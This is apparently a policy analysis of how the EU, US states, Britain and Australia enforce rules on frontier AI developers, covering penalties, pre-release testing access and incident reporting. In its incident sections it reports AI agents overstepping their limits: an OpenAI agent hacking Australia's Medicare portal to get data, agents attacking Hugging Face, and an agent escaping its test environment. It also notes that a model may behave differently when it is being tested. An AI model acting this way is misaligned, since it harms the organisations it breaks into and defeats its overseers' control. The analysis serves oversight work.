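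A developer that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million still has to publish a transparency report when it releases the model. However, the penalty clause applies only to larger developers, so the attorney general could not use it against a well-funded start-up that published nothing.

Illinois copied most of this in SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the bill on 7 July 2026 and that its annual audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York. Under the engrossed version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, rather than testing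 whether its model is dangerous.

The same version of the bill bans large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. This gives the state little power to stop a model, because the statement mostly covers the company's ownership, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A company could operate without a statement for a year for about $365,000 plus those fees.

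New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the legal site Mondaq. It probably belongs close to California's SB 53 on the scale, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template.

### What it costs to refuse

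For a company with worldwide turnover $T$ in the previous financial year, the maximum EU fine is

$$F = \max(0.03\,T,\ €15\text{ million}).$$

A hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The €15 million figure is the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The American maximums are much lower. Even if a dollar were worth a euro, the developer would have to commit 600 violations in California, or 201 in Illinois, to risk the same total. The EU maximum equals about 11 days of the developer's turnover, while California's maximum for one violation equals about 26 minutes. Amendments had already cut California's penalty from $10 million, or a little over four hours of turnover, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. The penalty clauses in California and Illinois don't specify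 whether a failure that lasts 30 days is one violation or 30, so the difference could be smaller for a long-running offence.

Suppose that completing the required safety work would delay a launch and cost the developer €50 million. A developer that cared only about money would do the work if it saw at least an 8.3% chance of paying the maximum EU fine of €600 million, because $0.083 \times 600 \approx 50$. In California, even if a $1 million penalty were certain, it would be much cheaper than the delay. Real companies also worry about their customers, staff and reputation, so a lawsuit by the state could matter much more to them than the penalty itself. But a scenario author who relies on reputation should say so, because it is a different mechanism from the fine.

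The actual fine may also be lower than the maximum. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A developer can refuse even a recall if it is willing to pay the fine. Suppose the invented developer earns €5 billion of its annual turnover in the EU, or about €13.7 million a day. If it ignored a recall and paid the maximum fine once, its EU revenue since the recall would exceed the fine after 44 days, although its profit would take longer to do so. The Commission would presumably bring another case, and few large companies would want to defy it so openly. Still, this weakens the claim that a developer can't refuse an enforceable order, so the coding should include the size of the penalty as well as the power.

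### The Commission's first four months

The Commission adopted the procedural regulation on 20 July 2026, before its powers took effect on 2 August. On 31 July it published details of a complaints channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on other developers' models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. I think the earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler is a lawyer who writes that his firm represents model providers, and 29 August was a Saturday.

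Accounts also differ on who received which questions. Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security and outside evaluations, and another about copyright and training data. It says more than 30 companies received the copyright requests because they had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab 48 instead links the figure of more than 30 to replies about safety and security. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Mondaq says Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. This reported confirmation is just enough evidence to code the power to demand documents as "in use".

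The requests were binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". They concerned general-purpose models, so they fell under Article 91 of the Act, which obliges the provider to answer. Article 101 allows fines for failing to do so. Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer "simple" requests about certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises under Article 75.

The Commission has also threatened to go further. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had acted outside their permitted limits, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. The threat doesn't meet the coding rule because the Commission had not yet ordered anything, though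 it may well influence a developer.

The Commission also had little practical ability to use its legal power to test models, because access to a model's weights is of little use without a secure place to examine them. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building secure environments for examining the most advanced models. It can appoint independent experts in the meantime, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

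In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies. The public record up to early December 2026 seems to show the EU using only one of its five powers, with no evaluation under Article 92, ordered change, withdrawal or fine. According to Mondaq, the AI Office is likely to publicise only some of its enforcement measures, so it may have taken steps that outsiders don't know about.

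### How long enforcement takes

How quickly the EU acted depends on which step counts as the beginning. The Commission sent its first requests about three weeks after its powers took effect, which is quick. But the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and developers' duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. A company that released a model in September 2025 could have ignored the rules for almost 11 months without risking a fine from the Commission.

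Regulators usually impose fines long after their first requests for information. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that etailment uses to illustrate what AI developers might face. Google had been subject to the law's obligations since March 2024. One case can't establish an average delay, and no law on frontier AI is old enough to provide one. For a scenario set in 2030, I would assume that a regulator with new powers sends its first requests within a few months and imposes its first large fine after about two years, with a wide margin of error on the timing of the fine.

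A frontier developer will probably have replaced its model within two years. A fine imposed that late can still deter the next offence, but it does not contain a dangerous release, so interim measures matter more in a scenario with fast AI progress.

The lack of a fine by December 2026 is weak evidence that the Commission is reluctant to use its powers. The Commission has five years to fine a developer for a given offence, and each formal step, such as an information request, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years (not counting time in court). Models on sale before August 2025 have a longer transition period, so in some cases the Commission may have had a legal reason to wait.

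### Enforcement in the states, and federal pre-emption

New York and Illinois cannot have an enforcement record in 2026, because their new laws don't take effect until January 2027. California's law has been in force since January 2026, but outsiders will find it hard to follow how the state uses it. Developers' incident reports and their summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. California will publish annual reports on incidents from January 2027, but it has to anonymise them. Court filings are a better source, because the attorney general has to sue to collect a penalty.

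Congress could also remove these powers. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A new federal statute could therefore change California's entries on the scale from "yes" to "no", and a federal contract could do the same for one company. Cities could not fill the gap, because SB 53 also blocks new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

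Under the engrossed Illinois bill, the state can let developers follow a federal law instead of the state's own rules if the federal law has equivalent rules on incident reporting and audits. Breaking the federal rules would then count as a violation of the Illinois act, so the state would keep its power to seek penalties. A scenario author who assumes that Congress has legislated by 2030 needs to specify whether the federal law replaces state enforcement or only the standards that states enforce.

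The European Commission's power to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, even though amendments adopted that year delayed other rules. Help Net Security reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, to August 2028.

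## Access to models before release

As far as outsiders know, the European Commission has not yet used its legal power to test models, while AISI has no such power but has tested models before launch since 2024. This contrast is the best evidence for treating access as the decisive part of capacity. A government that examines a model before release can find a danger before the public is exposed to it, then ask the developer for stronger safeguards or warn banks and hospitals without waiting for a statute or a court.

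In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A government warned early about this ability could start repairing its own systems before criminals had anything similar.

The value of a head start depends on how fast the government can use it. If it receives a model $d$ days before release, tests it for $t$ days and then needs $r$ days for repairs, its systems stay exposed after release for

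$$E = \max(0,\ t + r - d)$$

days. In October 2026 Narayan said that the British government's central monitoring service had cut the time it takes to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports. Suppose Britain had a model for 30 days and spent ten of them testing. At the old speed its systems would be exposed for 30 days after release, while at the new one it would finish repairs 12 days early.

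### Six things to record

"Britain has access" could describe very different arrangements. An author can make it more precise by recording six things:

- how many days before release the government gets the model
- how deeply it can examine the model
- whether it also sees models that the developer uses only internally
- whether access rests on a law, an agreement or a favour
- whether the testers may publish what they find
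- who gets the model before they do

Counting the days is hard because many developers now release a model in stages. Anthropic gave Mythos to roughly 50 organisations in April and expanded that to 200 on 2 June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. A government that received it in May would have had it before general release but after the first outside users. The author should count days to both points.

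Depth of access has roughly four levels. Testers with the ordinary interface see what a customer would see. If the developer removes the safeguards, testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. If they can also read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, they are more likely to notice when it has recognised that it is being tested. With the weights, they can retrain the model or study its internals. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers also need the ordinary version, because they cannot judge safeguards that the developer has switched off.

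Internal models matter because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. In 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government website, and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that this happened during testing. A government that got access only a week before launch could easily have been too late. CAISI has tested unreleased models, but NIST does not say whether developers show CAISI every model they use internally.

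The legal basis affects how long access is likely to last. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared AISI's work with that of the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He used the example to show that laws achieve little without expert institutions to enforce them. The comparison also weakens his argument, because Parliament gave those inspectors a right to enter the mills, while AISI's experts need an invitation.

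A government can also keep its access to models but lose the right to publish its findings, as CAISI did in June 2026. The findings may still reach ministers, but outsiders cannot check them and other countries cannot use them. In November Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other governments, according to 10 Downing Street. How much they gain will depend partly on what developers allow AISI to share.

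### From Bletchley to Mythos

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers and a group of governments agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not given AISI a model before launch, although Google DeepMind had allowed some access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

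The US made more specific arrangements in August 2024, when its testing body announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. That autumn the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. They published their findings in November and December, after each model had been released, so the public could not learn of any problems the governments found until after launch.

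In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, apparently as the only government body outside the US with access to it. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that in mid-May other European governments were still asking to test models like Mythos for their own security. This is good evidence that access does not depend only on a government's size or formal authority. The EU has a far larger market than Britain and was about to gain enforcement powers, but it did not have AISI's relationship with Anthropic.

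On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover evaluations before and after release, allow testing in classified environments, and let experts from across the US government take part. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June went further by creating a framework for the government to see the most capable models first. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes this as access 30 days before any other organisation. Mondaq's legal summary says "up to 30 days", which sets a maximum but no minimum. An author who codes the order as a 30-day head start assumes that developers always give the full period.

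The order makes the tests voluntary and rules out compulsory licensing. An early draft would have made them mandatory, and a later one set the period at 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the cut to 30 days because developers could do the government's tests alongside their other preparations and launch on time. He also wrote that the framework should cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". On that reading, the framework might not cover a model with ordinary hacking skills and a new ability to help design pathogens.

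The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. In his title, Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

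### The dispute over who tests first

The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, made the September 2026 request to withhold new models from AISI, according to Politico. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

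There is a reasonable case for the American position. A model that can find thousands of unknown flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and each additional tester increases the risk that it leaks. The US government also has many systems to repair.

But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software. If Britain tests after the US, the US uses all 30 days, and the developer launches on the 31st, Britain has no time to test before release. AISI can have ten days only if the Americans finish in 20 or the developer waits. Sacks valued the shorter period because nobody would have to wait. The two institutes avoided this problem in 2024 by testing together.

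News reports differ on how firm the request was. Politico used the word "asked", a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit described a policy that "required White House approval", and LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* called it a ban. None of them cites a legal order, so it is safest to code this as a request.

It is also unclear whether the request explains why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. AISI said in a letter that Anthropic had "made clear" that no organisation outside the US had the model, while Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic stated the restriction but not the reason for it. In that case, Anthropic treated AISI no better than any other foreign organisation, despite their long relationship.

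On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' questions about this. Narayan said the next day that the government had worked with Washington and the developers to "retain" access. The Indian Express notes that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

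Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon in his speech, and the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The speech therefore shows that AISI was testing a new American model in October, but not that it had received Mythos 5.1. An author should record AISI's access from Anthropic as unknown for that date.

Olson (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, argued in May that Britain was better placed than the US to oversee AI. She may be right about skill, but the events of September show that Britain can use this advantage only while Washington permits it.

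A British law would help with only part of this problem. If Parliament made early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, developers would find it harder to refuse AISI and would have a legal reason to turn down an informal American request. But if America issued a binding order, a developer would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market. Many might stay out, since Britain probably needs the models more than developers need British customers.

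### What developers changed after government tests

Access increases a government's capacity over developers only if the findings have some effect. NIST says its agreements support "voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples, though the developers have described some.

In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. In response, OpenAI fixed faults in the products and retrained some of the classifiers, the separate models that detect forbidden requests. That month Anthropic wrote that British and American testers had found a way to evade its safeguards on a wide range of requests. Anthropic redesigned the system to fix the underlying weakness rather than block only that attack.

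These are substantial changes, and neither AISI nor CAISI had the power to order them. The changes support the claim that a government can influence developers without a statute. But both accounts come from the companies, which benefit from appearing cooperative. Companies also employ their own testers, who might have found some of the same weaknesses a little later.

All of these changes were also fairly cheap for the developer, and neither account describes a company cancelling or postponing a launch because of a government test. Improving a classifier makes a product easier to sell, whereas a long delay helps competitors. There is therefore little evidence of what a developer would do if AISI found a danger that no quick fix could remove.

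That situation may arise soon. AISI told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November 2026 that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make it safer, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Burnham had questioned him about the risks two days earlier, but the report does not connect the two events, and Anthropic may already have decided on the delay. An author should count such a change as British influence only if the developer or the testers say which finding led to it.

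### What a short test can miss

The British and American institutes warned that they had limited time and resources when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Some failures are so rare that a few days of testing will probably miss them.

Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one out of every 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing this at least once in $n$ independent runs is

$$P = 1 - 0.999^{n}.$$

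If each run takes a day and the testers can do 20 at once, five days of access gives them 100 runs and about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. Thirty days gives them 600 runs and a 45% chance. For a 95% chance they would need about 3,000 runs, which would take 150 days. A body with enough computing power to do 100 runs at once could finish in 30 days, so resources can partly make up for a short period of access.

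The calculation optimistically assumes that testers recognise the failure when they see it and that the agent behaves during testing as it would in normal use. If the agent behaves differently during testing, extra runs may not help.

A test before release also covers only the version the developer supplies. In 2025, CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked. By OpenAI's account, CAISI then attacked the released product and found two security flaws that together could let an intruder control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Early access seems to have helped CAISI find the flaws, but an indicator that counted only tests before release would have excluded this result.

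### Coding two releases

The table codes AISI's access to two models, using what officials and news reports had made public by 12 October 2026.

| | Mythos 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Days before release | None before the first US users | Some before general release; number unknown |
| Depth | None | Unknown, though the tests cover safeguards |
| Internal models | Unknown | Unknown |
| Legal basis | Voluntary | Voluntary |
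| Right to publish | Does not apply | Unknown |
| Place in the queue | Behind selected US organisations | Ahead of the public; unknown relative to the US government |

The table lists AISI as testing Gemini before general release because Google had said it would restrict the model to vetted cyber security experts. This does not show whether AISI received the model before those experts did.

The entries marked "unknown" should stay that way. The skill of AISI's staff is not evidence that it had deep access to Gemini. Ministers could supply most of the missing values without revealing anything about the model, for instance by publishing the date AISI received it.

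The two releases have the same legal basis, even though AISI got one model and not the other. An author who recorded only Britain's agreements with developers would therefore have given Britain the same score for both. Recording only the tests would have revealed the difference, but not that the access to Gemini was just as easy to withdraw.

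## Training reports and incident disclosure

A government can't ask to test a model or investigate an accident that it doesn't know about. This is the best argument for treating information as the base of capacity. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Australia had a cyber agency, an AI Safety Institute and the ability to take the site offline, but it used none of them for almost three months, apparently because no official knew about the break-in.

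Information also affects how well governments legislate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait leave the public exposed. California's SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making developers disclose evidence that later laws can use.

Developers supply this information in two main ways. They notify a government that they are training a large model, and they report incidents.

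### Reporting a training run

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations to tell the U.S. government about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was $10^{23}$. The order relied on the Defense Production Act. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

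President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and did not need Congress. The voluntary testing framework of June 2026 did not restore the duty.

SB 53 uses the same $10^{26}$ threshold, but only to decide which companies the law covers. Those companies don't have to announce that a training run has begun. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). California may therefore learn about a powerful model before its release, though probably not before the developer has started using it.

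The EU duty applies earlier and to more models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. A developer that spread a run of $10^{26}$ operations evenly over 100 days would pass the threshold on day 10 and have to notify the Commission by day 24, 76 days before training ends. Since developers plan such runs in advance, the notice should usually come sooner.

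Regulators use computing power because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until there is a model to test. For a standard language model the total is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of one) and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. A model that uses 500 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is enough to require notice in the EU but would not have been enough under Biden's order.

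A capable model can also fall below both thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the EU threshold, yet V3 competed with leading American models of the time on many benchmarks.

Fixed thresholds for training computation miss more models as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, an ability that took $10^{26}$ operations in 2023 takes about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ in 2026. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a finished model reason for longer about each question, which uses computation not included in the training total.

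The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, but it then has to learn about the model in some other way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no computing threshold. This definition works for a research report but would be hard to follow as a reporting rule, because a developer would have to predict a model's abilities to know whether to announce the training run.

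An author writing a scenario set in 2030 should record both the reporting duty and the threshold that triggers it, then check whether the scenario's leading models would exceed that threshold.

### What developers must report after an incident

The three main sets of rules differ more in what counts as an incident than in their deadlines.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
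|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | Largely the same list as California |
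| To whom | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Start | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

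Developers can voluntarily sign the EU code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. They must then send updates and a final report.

If a model broke into a company's servers during a test and copied files, a signatory to the EU code might have five days to report it. In California, the developer would probably not have to report it, because nobody was hurt. The American state laws also set a high threshold for a catastrophe, at 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

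Zeng and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. They found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### When governments learned about the incidents of 2026

Four dates matter for each incident: when it happened, when the developer discovered it, when a government received notice, and when the public found out. News reports often treat the developer's discovery and the notice to government as one date, although delays in each have different causes.

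| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | Unconfirmed | 16 July by Hugging Face; about 21 July by OpenAI |
| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 30 July |
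| OpenAI agent's use of an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | Unconfirmed | By 25 September |

The Medicare breach is the best-documented case because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending as part of an internal exercise. When the agent could not get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into the Medicare portal. OpenAI began reviewing past training and testing after the Hugging Face attack and found the incident during that review.

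Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. On either country's calendar the gap was 83 days. The time before discovery and the time between discovery and notice make up the total:

$$83 = 54 + 29.$$

OpenAI took at most 54 days to discover the breach, since it had recorded the incident by 12 August and may have found it a little earlier. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the 29 days between 12 August and the notice. From then, California's 15-day limit would have required notice by 27 August, 69 days after the breach, and New York's 72-hour limit by 15 August, 57 days after it. Most of the delay came from poor monitoring, which neither deadline would have fixed.

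OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)).

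The notice took 29 days and still seems to have contained a significant mistake. OpenAI's email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and officials repeated this in a briefing for the minister. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's late September statement, which says the model retrieved "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics". An author who records only the date of a notice would miss the mistake.

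Hugging Face told the public about the intrusion before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 20 July. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The work of a good security team at the target can therefore sometimes substitute for a report from the developer. But Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, learned of its break-in from OpenAI.

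FedScoop reported that Obernolte mentioned OpenAI's role at a House hearing the day after the company made it public. His remark shows that Congress knew by then, but not whether OpenAI had told CAISI or the White House earlier.

The Anthropic incidents took place during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). If the first breach was in April, Anthropic disclosed it publicly 91 to 120 days later. Google confirmed in September events that had taken place in May, a gap of at least 93 days. Without the dates of discovery and notification, neither figure shows whether the company was slow to detect the incidents or slow to disclose them.

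OpenAI was much faster in September. According to California's later lawsuit, it detected an agent's escape from a test environment within minutes, although the training run continued for another two hours. It disclosed the incident within five days. The faster response may reflect better monitoring and public pressure after the earlier cases, though an incident with no government victim is also easier to announce.

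### Which laws required notice

No Australian law required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they could choose whether to notify the government, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

California's reporting law, SB 53, was in force during the Hugging Face attack, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Anthropic incidents and OpenAI's September case probably fell outside SB 53 too, since none of them is known to have injured anyone. New York's law had not yet taken effect.

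It is harder to establish whether the EU's duties applied. The AI Act's duties apply to providers that put models on the EU market, but the Medicare agent ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Hugging Face attack involved several models, at least one of them already public, so the duty may have applied there if the damage counted as serious. An author should code the EU value for that case as unknown.

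OpenAI now wants California to close the gap in its AI safety laws. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked for mandatory monitoring, during training and evaluation, for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This monitoring would cover an event like the Medicare break-in without requiring proof of physical harm.

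Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in November that the government would make AI incident reporting mandatory, but the recommendation he accepted was only to "consider" doing so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government intends to introduce its AI bill in 2027, so an author coding Australia for December 2026 should record no reporting duty, however likely one seems.

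### Unread reports and incidents that companies leave out

More reports may not increase capacity if nobody acts on them. OpenAI sent its email to a public address that Services Australia checked once a day, and the agency's cyber team read it almost 36 hours later. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, heard about it on 15 September, and the portal went offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email, a delay that a stricter deadline for OpenAI would not have shortened.

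The remedy is to decide in advance who will receive reports and how to sort them. Singer and colleagues treat this sorting as one of the main choices California faces in applying SB 53. The number of reports should also be manageable because few companies build frontier models. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, an office would receive about eight a week, which a small team could read. The number would be far higher if every company that uses AI had to report every fault.

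A more serious problem is that companies control what counts as an incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI offers some evidence for this. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but admitted more than 80 to investigators. If so, OpenAI had publicly reported at most about a third of the incidents. The allegations remain untested in court, and not all of the 80 were successful attacks. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, also accused the company of giving too little detail about dozens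 of the incidents.

California's suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state thus seems to have learned more from an investigation under general law than from the reporting duty it wrote for frontier AI. A reporting duty works better if someone can check the reports against the company's own records.

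Legislators can also reduce companies' discretion by listing specific events instead of degrees of harm. "The model entered a computer system without the owner's permission" leaves less room for argument than "critical safety incident". But writing such definitions can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the US still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

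### Measuring disclosure delay

A scenario author could use two indicators for information about incidents. The first is disclosure delay, measured with a rule like this:

This measure uses four dates for each case in which a frontier developer's model entered an outside organisation's system without permission: when the event happened, when the developer discovered it, when a named public body was first notified, and when a public account first identified the developer. All dates are recorded in one time zone, and unconfirmed dates are left blank. The delay before discovery and the delay from discovery to notification are reported separately.

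The measured disclosure delay depends on which public body is used as the endpoint. In the Medicare case, disclosure reached Services Australia 83 days after the event, the Signals Directorate after 88 days and the AI Safety Institute after 92. The 88-day figure is probably the most useful for judging national capacity, because the Signals Directorate could warn other agencies about the same kind of attack.

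A developer can also improve its delay figure by searching less for past incidents. Suppose a company notices three incidents as soon as they happen and reports each one two days later, for a median delay of two days. A more careful competitor does the same, then reviews its old records and reports ten more incidents, each at least 60 days old. Its median rises to at least 60 days even though it has told the government far more. OpenAI's review of tests going back to November 2025 could raise its own median in this way. Measuring only the delay from discovery to report avoids most of the distortion, but it relies on the developer's word for when it discovered each incident.

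The second indicator is the share of incidents that a government first learns about from the press. A high share suggests that its reporting channels don't work. But governments rarely disclose the dates of private warnings they receive. Of the five incidents discussed here (the four in the table and Google's), only the Medicare case has a confirmed notice before publication, so the share could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

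A low share can also be misleading. In a country where journalists can't report on AI companies freely, the government will rarely learn anything from the press first, whether or not developers tell it the truth. Governments can delay publication as well. In September the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without "mutual agreement".

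## Procurement, export controls and informal pressure

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all customers worldwide after receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department that day (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The department used export law and had no AI statute to rely on.

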